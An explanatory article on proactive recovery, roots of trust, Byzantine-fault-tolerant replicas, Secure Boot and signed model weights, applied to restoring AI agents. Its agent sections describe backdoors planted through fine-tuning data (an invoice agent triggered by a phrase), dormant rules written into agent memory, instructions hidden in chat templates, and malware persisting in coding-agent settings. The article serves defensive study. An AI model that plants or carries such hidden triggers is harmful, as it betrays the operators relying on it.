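# Corrupted recovery images and the root of trust for restoring AI agents

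## What recovery restores and what it must trust

Proactive recovery limits how long an intruder can hold a computer. Each machine that runs a service restarts on a schedule, even if nobody has detected a fault, and reloads its code and data from a stored copy that its operators presume is clean. The technique comes from research on replicated servers, where the stored copy is an operating system and a program. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools) can restart the same way, but its stored copy includes billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code, and often notes that the agent wrote for itself.

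### Replicas, faults and scheduled restarts

Suppose a bank keeps its ledger on four replicas, machines that hold the same data and process the same requests. An attacker takes over one of them, which may then fall silent, give wrong answers, or give different answers to different clients. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, meaning that the faulty machine may do anything. Since the bad machine may never reply, the service has to be able to proceed on three replies. But the machine that stayed silent may be a good one that is only slow, in which case the bad one is among the three. The two true replies then outvote the false one. With only three machines, the service would have to proceed on two replies, and if one were false there would be no majority. In general, if up to f of n replicas may be faulty, where f is called the fault threshold, the service has to proceed on n − f replies.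 Up to f of these may be false, which leaves at least n − 2f true ones, so a true majority is guaranteed only if n − 2f > f. The smallest n that satisfies this is 3f + 1, which is the usual size of such a group according to Rodrigues and Liskov in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Long-Lived Systems*.

The threshold applies to machines that are faulty at the same time, which is a weakness in any service that runs for years. An attacker can compromise one of the bank's machines in January, leave it working normally, and pass the threshold by compromising a second in June. Rodrigues and Liskov describe a "lying in wait" attack of this kind, in which corrupted code performs properly until enough machines are compromised, and then all of them destroy their data together. They treat the defence as a race between the attack window, which is the time a particular attack needs to compromise more than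 f replicas, and the window of vulnerability, which is the time the system allows for it. If the system never repairs or replaces faulty machines, the window of vulnerability is as long as the system's life, and some attack will probably succeed.

Scheduled restarts shorten it. In the scheme that Rodrigues and Liskov summarise, a hardware timer interrupts each machine, for example every ten minutes, and hands control to a small monitor program. The monitor restarts the machine, which reloads its code from a read-only disk and then corrects its data. It does so even when the machine looks healthy, because a machine lying in wait would look healthy too. An attacker who needs three weeks per machine can no longer collect two of them. (A bug that all four machines share is another matter: one well-aimed request to each can bring them all down almost at once, and no practical schedule is fast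 enough for that.)

All of this depends on an assumption about the code a machine has just reloaded, which Rodrigues and Liskov state as "at this point the code is correct". They note that somebody with physical access could swap the disk for one that holds a bad copy. The restart would then install a fault instead of removing one. If four healthy machines all loaded the same bad copy, one round of restarts would make all of them faulty.

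### The recovery image and its root of trust

A recovery image is the stored copy of the code, data or model weights from which a machine or agent is restored. An operator can check it with a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. But some program has to compute the hash, and something else has to have loaded that program intact. *Roots of Trust*, a project overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a security mechanism built in software depends on every component underneath it, and that a vulnerability in any of them can undermine it.

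The regress has to stop at the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes is correct and nobody checks. NIST's glossary entry *roots of trust* defines it as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted." An ISO/IEC definition, which the Estonian security glossary AKIT reproduces in its entry *root of trust*, requires the component to always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected."

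"Trusted" is a misleading word here. Segall (2012), in the course slides *What is Trusted Computing?*, takes it to mean predictable and adds, "Trusted is not the same as good!" Segall gives two reasons for trusting a component. The first is evidence, which attestation can supply. In attestation, a machine's hardware signs a report of its measurement (the hash of the software or weights it loaded), and others compare that with the value they expect. The second reason is having no choice, which is the case with a root of trust. Secure Boot, which stops a PC from starting unapproved software, also has to begin from something it cannot check.

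### Integrity, authenticity and harmlessness

An operator who calls a recovery image "good" may mean that nobody has altered it (integrity), that it comes from the approved source (authenticity), or that it behaves well when it runs (harmlessness). Digital signatures help the operator check the first two. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), says that signing an AI model proves its origin and gives assurance that it hasn't been altered, but doesn't by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on training. A producer can also sign a claim about behaviour, such as a test score, but the signature shows only that the producer made the claim, not that it is true. If the claim is false, the customer's remedy is to trust that producer less next time.

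An integrity check can show only that an image has not changed since a particular moment, usually when somebody hashed or signed it. CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and its publication. A signature made at publication would then protect the tampered version.

A recent attack on ordinary software shows that a package can have a valid record of its origin and still be malicious. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a JavaScript project, each with a cryptographically valid record of its origin. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, reconstructed the attack. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated job ran their version with the project's own permissions. That code planted files in a cache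 that the official release job later loaded. Once inside the release job, the malicious code read a signing credential from memory and published the packages. The records accurately named TanStack's repository and release job.

The packages TanStack never meant to release came through its approved channel, which is all a downloader can check, though one could fairly object that they were not authentic in any useful sense. SLSA argues that a build service that properly isolated its jobs from one another would have blocked this attack. It would also shift reliance from each developer to whoever runs the service, so that "the trust root moves rather than disappears". Isolation would still not establish whether the source code was written with good intentions.

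The mismatch can run the other way too. An engineer's unsigned emergency repair may be perfectly harmless and still fail every check.

### What an AI agent consists of

A file server consists of code and data, and its designers know which is which. An agent has more layers, starting with the base weights, the numbers that a model has after pretraining on a very large body of text. Post-training, mainly reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples, turns these into a model that follows instructions or acts as an agent. It may change weights throughout the model, or it may add an adapter, a small separate set of weights that loads alongside the originals.

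The model keeps nothing between calls. Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, describe it as stateless, meaning that each answer depends on the weights and the text the caller supplies. The rest of the agent supplies that text and acts on the result. A system prompt and configuration files give standing instructions. Memory carries notes and preferences from one session to the next. Tools are pieces of code that read files, send messages or run programs, and skills are written procedures for using them. The program that runs all this, usually called the harness, chooses what goes into the model's context window (the limited text it can take in at once). It also executes the tool calls that the model writes, adds their results to the text and calls the model again.

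Much of what recovery restores is ordinary files. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) sort what persists between sessions into rule files, things the agent left behind in earlier work (patches, tool outputs, copies of what it read) and outside documentation. In a small experiment, they gave coding agents nine tasks, each of which depended on one written rule, and ran each task four times. With the rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed the rule in all four runs on eight of the nine tasks. With the same rules in AGENTS.md, which Claude Code does not load by default, it followed the rule in none of the four runs on three of those eight. So an operator can restore a file byte for byte and still not restore the agent's behaviour if the harness has changed in the meantime.

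Model files often come with a chat template, a short script that formats the conversation before the model receives it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists these templates among the places where an attacker can hide instructions without changing the weights. Checking only a hash of the weights would not detect instructions hidden this way.

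"Restoring the agent" can therefore mean several different operations. In the table, a state snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's working state, such as its memory and files, and a model checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at some point in training.

| Restoration | What it resets | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| New session | The context window: conversation, tool results, unfinished reasoning | Weights, instructions, saved memory, tools, harness |
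| Restored memory | Saved notes, back to the date of the state snapshot, and any other files the snapshot covers | Weights, files outside the snapshot, anything bad that was already in it |
| Reloaded weights | Changes to the running copy of the model since it was last loaded | Everything the stored weights already encode; memory, instructions, tools |
| Earlier model checkpoint | Whatever later training added | Everything learned up to that checkpoint; memory, instructions, tools |
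| Retraining from the base | All post-training, including adapters | The base weights; faults in any post-training data used again; memory, instructions, tools |
| Retraining from scratch | All weights | Faults in any training data or code used again; memory, instructions, tools |

Starting a new session does not fully reset an agent. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) distinguishes session information, which disappears when the session ends, from knowledge in the weights, which remains. Anything the agent saved outside the context window also survives. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that coding agents save drafts and workspace files there on purpose, because an interruption would otherwise wipe out the state of the task.

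When an agent's memory is restored from a snapshot, the agent loses the legitimate notes it has made since then along with the bad ones. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) counts this loss separately from the success of the restoration. Restoration can also miss copies of a poisoned note, because the agent may have condensed the note into a summary before anybody noticed it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore calls for a rollback to cover summaries as well as the original memory. According to the survey, existing studies motivate this requirement but don't prove it.

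The last four rows go progressively deeper into the model, but none covers the agent's memory. Matsuoka illustrates this gap with a two-stage attack in which one message writes a dormant rule into the agent's memory and a later message triggers it. Replacing the weights between the two messages leaves the rule in place. Rebuilding the memory from records of known origin can remove it, but would not remove a rule stored in the weights. Configuration files have already been attacked in a similar way. By Matsuoka's account, the malware campaign that hit TanStack also wrote a startup command into the settings of coding agents, where it ran at the start of each session.

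### Backdoors and dispositions

Suppose a firm uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices, and someone slips doctored examples into its fine-tuning data. The agent now approves any invoice that contains the words "harbour dues prepaid", whatever the amount, and handles all other invoices correctly. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. A trigger, formally called a "backdoor pattern", need not be a phrase. NIST's glossary entry for *backdoor pattern* gives the example of a white square in the images that a vision model classifies.

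The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If an auditor somehow knew the trigger phrase, put it into 200 invoices that the agent ought to reject, and saw the agent approve 188, the rate would be 94 per cent. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) pairs this rate with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. A well-made backdoor does not change clean accuracy. Khilar (2026) points out in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* that nothing in the model's ordinary behaviour then reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

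Suppose instead that nobody doctored anything. The firm trained the agent on conversations that suppliers had rated for friendliness, and the agent now gives way to any supplier who insists. This is a disposition, a general tendency that needs no planted trigger. The familiar example in language models is sycophancy, which *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) describes as siding with users' beliefs at the expense of factual accuracy. A disposition can show up in everyday use, so in one way it is easier to find than a backdoor. But there is no phrase to search for, and it may be hard to say how often the agent must give way before its politeness counts as a fault.

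The border between the two is not sharp. A trigger can be a natural combination of topics, a date, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, and "the supplier insists" is not very different from these. Matsuoka writes the trigger as a yes-or-no test T(x, e, m, h) on the current input x, the environment e, the memory m and the harness h. Testing a model in a chat window therefore cannot clear it for use inside an agent, because the environment, memory and harness are missing or different. The formula also allows the hidden rule itself to sit in memory or configuration while the weights are clean.

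Restarting the invoice agent has different effects depending on where its rule about harbour dues is stored. Restoring an older snapshot may remove the rule from the agent's notes, but if it is in the fine-tuned weights, every scheduled reload puts it back, and every hash and signature will match. Operators can prove that an agent was restored from the approved image. That leaves open what justifies believing the image is harmless, and what a restart still achieves when the memory, fine-tuning data or base weights behind it are harmful.

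## Replicated services that restart from protected code

In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, Castro and Liskov (2000) described the first replicated service to use proactive recovery against Byzantine faults, and tested it on a networked file server. Messadi, Gerber and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to rented cloud machines in a system called Naboris, described in *TEE-Assisted Recovery and Upgrades for Long-Running BFT Services*. Both systems give good grounds for believing that a restarted machine runs the approved code, but this doesn't show that the code itself is sound. Castro and Liskov mostly assume that it is, while Messadi and colleagues expect it to contain flaws that somebody will have to find and patch.

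### Three components the attacker cannot reach

The file server's replicas all start in the same state and run the same deterministic program, so if they process the same requests in the same order, they end up with the same files. One replica, the primary, numbers each request, and the others confirm the order by voting. A client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas have sent it, because at least one of those must be healthy. Every replica keeps a log of recent requests and takes a snapshot of its state after every 128 requests. Once enough of the others have reported the same snapshot, it can drop the older part of the log.

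An attacker who controls a replica could cancel its restart, or copy its secret keys and impersonate it afterwards. Castro and Liskov therefore assume three components that nobody can alter without physical access to the machine. A watchdog timer triggers the restarts. Read-only memory holds the public keys of the other replicas and the monitor program that carries out the restarts. A secure coprocessor, a separate chip, keeps the replica's private key and signs messages without revealing it. The chip also has a counter that never goes backwards, and it adds the current count to whatever it signs, so an attacker can't record a signed message and later pass it off as new. If an intruder does get physical access, Castro and Liskov rely on human administrators.

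Castro and Liskov write that earlier proactive schemes assumed the whole program sits in read-only memory. Their own design needs only the monitor there, which is easier to arrange on ordinary hardware, but the operating system and the file server then need separate protection. In the 2000 design, they sit on a disk that an operator write-protects by closing a physical switch. Two years later, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* added an alternative in which the read-only memory holds a hash of the correct code, which takes only a few bytes however large the program is. The monitor checks the stored copy against this hash and, if they don't match, fetches a good copy from another replica.

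Both methods define "correct code" as whatever the operator put on the disk, or hashed, at installation, and neither evaluates the code itself.

### What happens at a restart

When the timer fires, the monitor saves the replica's log and files to disk and reboots the machine from the protected code. The reboot removes any program the attacker left behind. The monitor keeps the data because the machine is probably healthy, and a healthy machine that lost its files and its record of past votes would be as bad as a faulty one. If another replica were faulty at the time, a restart that wiped the data could push the group past its fault threshold.

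So the replica keeps data that it can't yet trust. It first discards the keys it shares with clients and sends the other replicas new keys to use for messages to it. It then rejects any message authenticated with the old keys. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied those keys could send it false messages in the other replicas' names and spoil the recovery.

Next the replica works out how much of its own log to trust. Suppose that f = 1 and that an intruder has planted log entries for requests numbered in the millions, although the group has only reached about 1,400. The replica asks the other three for the number of their last snapshot and of the last request whose order they have settled. All three report 1,280 for the snapshot and roughly 1,400 for the request. The recovering replica adopts a snapshot number reported by one replica only if 2f other replicas have reported a snapshot number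 no higher and f others have settled a request numbered at least that high. The value 1,280 meets both conditions. The planted numbers would fail the second, because no other replica has settled a request near them. The recovering replica adds the length of the log, 256 requests, to 1,280 and gets a limit of 1,536. It discards every entry above the limit and sends no messages about later requests until it has a confirmed snapshot from that point or beyond.

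The replica then sends the group a recovery request, which the coprocessor signs together with its counter. The other replicas refuse the request if it is a replay, or if they recently accepted one from the same machine, because an attacker could otherwise keep them busy with endless recoveries. They number an accepted request like any other, and when they execute it they also change their own keys. This sets a second limit on the damage, because they will not accept messages that the attacker forged for requests numbered above it. If the recovery request is number 1,410, the second limit is 1,664, which is the nearest multiple of 128 below that number (1,408) plus 256. The recovery is complete when the group has confirmed a snapshot at the higher of the two limits, here 1,664.

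Meanwhile, the replica checks its files. It divides them into four-kilobyte pages and keeps a hash of each page, a hash for each block of 256 pages, and so on up to a single hash for the whole file system. It gets the correct hashes from the group, starting with a top hash that at least f + 1 replicas confirm. Then it recomputes the hash of every page it holds and fetches the pages that are out of date or don't match. It can fetch a page from a single replica, even an untrustworthy one, because a false page would not match its hash.

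### The window of vulnerability and its cost

Castro and Liskov guarantee correct service as long as no more than f replicas become faulty within any period of length

T_v = 2T_k + T_r.

Here T_v is the window of vulnerability, T_k is the longest time a healthy machine goes without changing its keys, and T_r is the longest time between when a replica becomes faulty and when it recovers. The first term is needed because replicas act on bundles of matching messages from their peers, and the messages in one bundle may have been sent up to 2T_k apart. If the window covered only T_r, a bundle could contain more than f messages from machines that were faulty when they sent them, even though no more than f were ever faulty at once.

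The operators control T_k and how often the timer fires. They have less control over T_r, because an attacker who floods the network can slow a recovery. So Castro and Liskov have the replicas time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator when one takes too long.

They measured how much recoveries slow the server, using four replicas and a benchmark that imitates software development by copying, reading and compiling source files. The slowdown in the table is relative to the same replicated server without recoveries.

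| File system | Reboot time | Longest recovery | Time between a machine's restarts | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB | 30 s | 42.6 s | 3.5 min | 4 min | 16% |
| 205 MB | 1 s | 13.3 s | 1 min | 1.5 min | 27% |
| 1 GB | 30 s | 143.7 s | 10 min | 10.5 min | 2% |

The replicas take turns, so the interval between one machine's restarts has to be at least four times as long as a recovery. With the small file system most of the recovery time went on the reboot. With the large one, checking and fetching pages took 107 of the 144 seconds. The amount of state therefore sets a floor under the window, and a service with far more data than this would need a faster way of checking it. (Castro and Liskov suggest a write-protected daily backup, so that a machine has to check only the pages that have changed since.)

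These measurements show the system's speed but not its security, because nobody attacked it. Software simulated the coprocessor, the read-only memory and the timer, and a pause of one or thirty seconds stood in for a reboot.

Besides the slowdown, tolerating a fault during recovery requires extra machines. A rebooting replica can't answer, so for that half-minute a group of four has already used up its one permitted fault. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues avoid this by adding replicas. For a service of this type they require 3f + 2k + 1, where k is the number of machines that may recover at the same time. With f = 1 and k = 1, that is six machines instead of four.

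### Restart intervals and a bad image

Restarting more often reduces the risk from intrusions, but not the risk that the recovery image was bad from the start. Suppose intruders break into a replica at random moments, at an average rate of λ, and the replica restarts after every interval of length T. The chance of at least one successful intrusion before the next restart is 1 − e^(−λT). If q is the chance that the recovery image was bad from the start, the chance that the replica is bad at some point during the interval, for either reason, is 1 − (1 − q)e^(−λT). The table uses invented values of one intrusion per hundred days for λ and 2 per cent for q.

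| Restart interval | Chance of an intrusion before the next restart | Chance that the image was bad from the start | Chance that the replica is bad at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25.9% | 2% | 27.4% |
| 1 day | 1.0% | 2% | 3.0% |
| 1 hour | 0.04% | 2% | 2.04% |
| 10 minutes | 0.007% | 2% | 2.01% |

Restarting daily instead of monthly greatly reduces the risk, but restarting every ten minutes instead of hourly barely reduces it further. By then, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the recovery image, and that risk, q, does not depend on the restart interval, T.

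The contrast is sharper for the group as a whole. For simplicity, this estimate assumes that all four replicas restart together and that intrusions are independent. The chance that two or more replicas are compromised in the same interval, at some time in a year, is about 19 per cent with daily restarts and 0.15 per cent with restarts every ten minutes. The chance of a bad image is 2 per cent in both cases, and all four machines would load it. Restarting every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, doesn't reduce that chance because the machine loads the same image every time.

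A constant λ probably understates the risk. *Secure Proactive Recovery*, by Mehresh, Upadhyaya and Kwiat, points out that a machine restored to its former state has the same vulnerabilities, which the attacker already knows, so the second break-in may take less time than the first. The paper also describes a "quiet invader" who studies a few machines without disturbing anything, prepares attacks on f + 1 replicas, and launches them all at once. The preparation may take months, but only the attack has to fit between restarts, and it may take just minutes. Operators still have to choose the restart interval and f in advance. Sousa and colleagues advise basing both on the expected rate of faults, which is not much more than a guess when the attacker is a determined human.

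q includes the risk that someone swaps the disk after the image is approved, which rebooting alone would never reveal. Rodrigues and Liskov combine proactive recovery, which repairs machines without detecting what was wrong with them, with attestation, which detects bad code but doesn't repair it. At each restart, the machine's secure chip stores a measurement of everything the machine loaded, from the lowest-level firmware to the service itself. A separate monitoring system regularly sends each replica a new random number, and the replica returns it with the stored measurement and a signature. If the measurement is wrong, the monitoring system immediately removes the machine and another replaces it. If no valid answer comes, the monitoring system keeps trying for a long time before giving up on the machine, because otherwise an attacker could get healthy replicas removed just by flooding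 them with traffic.

This would catch a swapped disk at the first probe after the restart. But the stored measurement dates from that restart, so it cannot reveal a later break-in. Rodrigues and Liskov considered measuring the running code as well, but saw that an attack can leave the code unchanged and alter only the working data in memory. The monitoring system also relies on an operator to supply the correct measurement. If the image was already bad when the operator approved it, every probe gets a valid reply.

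### Errors that all the replicas share

Comparing page hashes has a similar limit, because it only repairs a replica whose files differ from the group's. Castro and Liskov define a replica's state as correct if it equals the result of running the agreed requests, in the agreed order, through the service's program. The definition does not specify what the files should contain.

If the program behind the bank's ledger rounds interest the wrong way, all four replicas compute the same wrong balance. Their hashes match, so a recovering replica finds nothing to fix. If an engineer then corrected the balance by hand on one machine, its next recovery would undo the correction because the corrected page wouldn't match the other replicas' copies. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their approach can't mask an error that occurs at all replicas at the same time. It does mask errors that depend on chance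 or timing, which tend to affect only one machine. Castro and Liskov think these errors are the most persistent because they are the hardest to find.

A user with write access, or a thief with that user's password, can also fill a shared file with garbage. The replicas will agree on the order of these writes and store the garbage in every copy. Castro and Liskov defend against this with access control, which includes revoking a user's permissions while the service runs. That limits further damage but doesn't restore the old contents. Recovery doesn't either, because it brings a replica up to date with the group, and the replicas discard older snapshots once they have confirmed a newer one. To restore the file, somebody would need a backup from before the bad writes and a way to tell when those writes began.

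The comparison relies on at most f replicas being faulty, the same limit that recovery is meant to maintain. A recovering replica accepts a top hash if f + 1 replicas report it. If f + 1 replicas are faulty and agree on a false hash, the recovery protocol will install their version of the files on a machine that was healthy until then.

### Naboris: a proof of recovery in place of the timer

Anyone who rents computers may be unable to use a watchdog timer, since Messadi and colleagues know of no cloud provider that guarantees its customers a restart. But replicas can't be relied on to schedule their own restarts. Sousa and colleagues explain that a compromised replica can delay its recovery, for example by slowing its clock, until the attacker has had time to take more than f machines. Naboris works without forcing faulty replicas to restart. The other replicas exclude a replica when its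 turn to restart comes, and let it back in only when it can prove that it has restarted.

The proof relies on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the company running the physical host can't read or alter it. The processor can also sign attestation reports for these machines. Messadi and colleagues used SEV-SNP, AMD's version of the technology.

The replicas jointly keep a recovery counter. Suppose it stands at 41 and the four replicas are numbered 0 to 3. Each replica has its own timer, and when f + 1 replicas report that their timers have expired, the group votes to raise the counter to 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so replica 2 is the next to recover. A helper program on replica 2's host, which regularly polls the group for the current count, starts a second virtual machine next to the old one, with 42 as a launch setting. The processor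 includes that number in every report it signs for the new machine, and neither the host nor the machine itself can change it after launch. The old machine was launched with 38, so it can't impersonate the new one.

The new machine generates fresh keys and asks to join. The other replicas check that the report covers those keys, that the counter value is 42, that the chip's certificates are genuine, and that the measurement matches that of at least 2f + 1 replicas. If these checks pass, they admit the machine. The old machine then gives it the key to an encrypted disk that holds the old machine's data. If an attacker controls the old machine and withholds the key, the new one starts from a snapshot that the other replicas supply. In either case, the new machine checks its log much as in Castro and Liskov's protocol and fetches whatever is missing or corrupt.

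Comparing measurements is of little use unless they cover the whole system. AMD's standard measurement covers only the first firmware that the virtual machine loads, so an attacker could substitute a malicious operating system kernel without changing the measurement. Messadi and colleagues extend the coverage by including hashes of the kernel and the startup files in the measured firmware. A further hash covers the entire main file system, which stays read-only while the machine runs. They also need reproducible builds, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same image, because otherwise healthy replicas would reject one another.

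Messadi and colleagues compared Naboris with their own implementation of Castro and Liskov's protocol on ordinary virtual machines. A recovery took about 64 seconds in Naboris and 19 seconds in the older protocol. Much of the difference came from booting, which took 32 seconds in Naboris and 10 in the older protocol, because the processor has to prepare the encrypted memory. Exchanging attestation reports took 8 milliseconds, compared with about 53 microseconds for the older protocol's key message, but this difference is negligible next to the boot time. Throughput stayed steady during recoveries, apart from brief drops in both systems when the primary was recovered and another replica had to take over its role. The old virtual machine can keep running while the new one starts, so a slow recovery is less disruptive than on a physical server. As with the file server, the experiments measured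 performance and did not include an attack.

Naboris does not guarantee that a recovery will happen, because a hostile host can prevent it by not starting the new machine. The group then has one fewer replica. If more than f hosts do this at the same time, the service stops, although it still gives no wrong answers. Messadi and colleagues accept this risk. They argue that an administrator will notice a missing replica and that a cloud provider has a reputation to lose. Both arguments are reasonable for a commercial provider, but they are weaker if an intruder has taken over the hosts.

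The root of trust has moved into AMD's processor, which can be attacked in known ways. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* describes TEE.fail, which uses a device between the processor and its memory chips to extract secret keys, including those for attestation. The attack needs physical access, which a cloud provider's staff have but a customer doesn't. Anyone with a processor's attestation key could sign a report giving the right measurement and counter value for a machine that has neither. Messadi and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware from their threat model.

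They exclude rollback attacks too, in which the host gives a restarting machine an old copy of its own data. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains why the hardware doesn't prevent this. The hardware protects a program only while it is running. After a restart, it can confirm that it wrote the stored data, but not that this is the latest version. A replica that starts from old data may have lost the record of votes it has already cast, and can contradict them even though its code is intact. The paper proves that, for a simple service that only reads and writes values, tolerating such machines can take as many replicas as tolerating malicious ones. If one replica may fail and may also roll back, while others restart normally, the service needs four replicas, instead of the three it would need if replicas could only crash. The paper also shows that the obvious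 remedy, in which the machine asks enough of the others for their state and copies the most recent, is unsafe, and it identifies errors of this sort in some published designs.

The counter is predictable because it goes up by one each time. A hostile host could apparently start a virtual machine today with next month's value, let an attacker break into it in the meantime through a bug in the application, and present it when the counter reached that value. The report would still be genuine, because it describes only what the machine loaded at launch. Replacing the counter with an unpredictable number would prevent this.

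### When the approved code has a flaw

Designs that use protected hardware often assume that an attacker cannot compromise the code inside it. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, assume in *Breaking Fault Lines* that an attacker who controls the host cannot make the protected component run anything but the attested program. On that assumption, if every replica has such a component, the service needs only 2f + 1 replicas, because the hardware prevents a replica from sending conflicting messages to different peers. The assumption is easier to defend for their component, which is a small piece of the voting protocol, than for a whole application. Messadi and colleagues put the whole application inside, and assume that a bug in it can give an attacker complete control of the replica. They therefore keep 3f + 1 replicas, which means four machines instead of three when f = 1, because they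 do not treat a correct measurement as evidence of correct behaviour.

The fourth machine helps as long as the attacker has exploited the bug on only one replica. But the replicas admit a newcomer because its measurement matches their own, which shows only that they all run the same code, so any flaw in that code is present in every replica. A restart removes the attacker but not the flaw, so the attacker can re-enter a machine that has a valid proof of recovery. Running different software on different replicas would be one remedy, but a replica with a different build would fail the admission check.

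Restarting a replica can't fix a bug in its image, so Naboris also supports upgrades. An administrator builds a corrected image and sends the group a command with the new measurement. The replicas vote on the command as they would on any other request, so they all switch to the new value at the same point in the sequence. Each machine then loads the corrected image when its turn comes to recover. If a host tries to keep a replica on the old, vulnerable version, the group no longer admits it. Castro and Liskov's design has no equivalent. Its switch stops an attacker from altering the code on the disk, but it also means that somebody has to visit the machine to fix a known bug.

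This is only a partial answer, because it covers only flaws that somebody has discovered and fixed. It also takes time. Building the image took about five minutes in the tests, while the old replicas kept working, but Messadi and colleagues expect several hours between recoveries in normal use. If the interval is six hours and upgrades wait for the regular schedule, the last of four replicas gets the patch up to a day after the first announcement. Attackers can often use a published patch to locate the bug, so the risk may be highest during that day.

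When the replicas vote on an upgrade, they agree that the command arrived and on its place in the order, but they don't examine the new image. A malicious administrator, or someone who has stolen the administrator's credentials, could announce the measurement of a malicious image, and the healthy replicas would then admit only machines that run it. In the design by Messadi and colleagues, the source code is public and the build is reproducible, so a customer can rebuild the image and confirm that its measurement matches the one the replicas report. The customer can then tell which source code the service runs, but still has to read and test that code to find out whether it is harmless.

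## Secure Boot, signed recovery software and signed model weights

The replicas in a service such as Naboris all run one image, so the group can accept only a single measurement. A PC has to start software from many companies, in many versions, and nobody could keep a list of every acceptable hash. Secure Boot therefore accepts any startup program that carries an approved signature, unless the program is on a list of forbidden ones. This makes updates and repairs easy, but an old program with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so PCs accept it until somebody adds it to the forbidden list. Publishers of AI models have begun to sign their weights in a similar way, but they have not yet built much of a list of forbidden weights.

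### The chain of checks at startup

A PC starts by running its firmware, the software stored on its circuit board. The firmware prepares the hardware, picks a disk and runs the boot loader, a small program that finds the operating system and starts it. Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the standard that most PC firmware follows. As the US National Security Agency (NSA) explains in *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware runs a program only if an allow list, called DB, covers it and a deny list, called DBX, does not. Either list can contain hashes, which each cover a single program, and certificates, which each hold a public key and cover everything signed with the matching private key.

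The firmware's own checks end with the boot loader. The boot loader then checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel may check its drivers. If one program in this chain skips its check, everything after it can be malicious while the PC still reports that Secure Boot is on.

Changes to the lists need signatures too. The holder of a Key Exchange Key can change DB and DBX, and the holder of the Platform Key, usually the PC's manufacturer, can change the Key Exchange Keys. Nothing on the machine checks the Platform Key, so it belongs to the root of trust along with the firmware code that checks signatures. The NSA describes a case called PKFail, in which manufacturers shipped devices with leaked test keys that attackers could use to bypass Secure Boot.

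In practice, Microsoft decides most of what may run. Most PCs leave the factory with Microsoft's certificates in DB, one for Windows and another for other companies' startup programs, such as Linux boot loaders, disk encryption and recovery tools. A company submits its program to Microsoft, which reviews and signs it. ESET, a security company, says the published requirements don't make clear what the review includes.

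Measured boot uses similar hashes but doesn't block anything. Before each program runs, the PC stores a measurement of it in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), so that it can later prove to a remote server what ran, a process called attestation. Secure Boot can't prove to another machine what it allowed. If an attacker replaces this year's boot loader with one from 2015 that has a known flaw, Secure Boot accepts the old loader if its signature is valid and nobody has revoked it, but a server that checks for this year's hash will detect the change. The NSA warns that some administrators wrongly assume Secure Boot must be on because they use the TPM.

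### What NIST requires of a recovery image

Secure Boot can refuse to run a damaged program, but it doesn't repair it. NIST covers firmware repair in its guideline SP 800-193, published in May 2018. The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) divides the work among three roots of trust.

| Root of trust for | Its task | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Check the signature on new firmware before installing it | A protected store of public keys and a signature-checking algorithm |
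| Detection | Look for corruption in the firmware and its essential settings, and start a recovery if there is any | Reference information, such as hashes, that an attack on the firmware cannot alter |
| Recovery | Obtain an authentic image and restore the device from it | A protected local copy, or the location of a remote one |

Under the draft, a device that stores its recovery image locally has to protect it from unauthorised changes, and should protect it separately from the firmware in use so that one attack can't corrupt both. Anyone who replaces the stored image has to supply a signed update or be physically present. If the device fetches the image from elsewhere, it has to check the signature before restoring it. *Signed Recovery*, which documents the open-source firmware code EDK II, describes a typical arrangement in which the original firmware contains the manufacturer's public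 key, and a small recovery module uses that key to check the image before handing over control.

These rules cover where the image came from and whether anyone has altered it. Regenscheid says a device should return to a state of integrity but deliberately leaves open which one, listing the last working state, the factory defaults and the newest firmware among the options. For settings, the draft allows a device to treat a copy as "known good" because the device has restarted successfully with it. Malicious settings that let the device start would pass that test.

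Regenscheid warns that an administrator's policy may call for restoring the same firmware version that the attackers broke into, which "may lead to an attack/recovery cycle." The draft says that recovery should resist an unauthorised return to an earlier version with a security weakness, and should lead to a recent version. It can't ban old versions altogether, because sometimes the new one doesn't work.

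### A flaw in signed recovery products

In July 2024, ESET found a security flaw (CVE-2024-7344) in SysReturn, a PC recovery product from Howyar Technologies. SysReturn included a startup program that Microsoft had signed with its certificate for other companies' software. This program loaded a second program from a file on the disk, using its own routine instead of the firmware's standard loading function, which checks signatures. The routine didn't check them, so it would run whatever the file contained, even with Secure Boot on. ESET found the same component in recovery products from six other companies.

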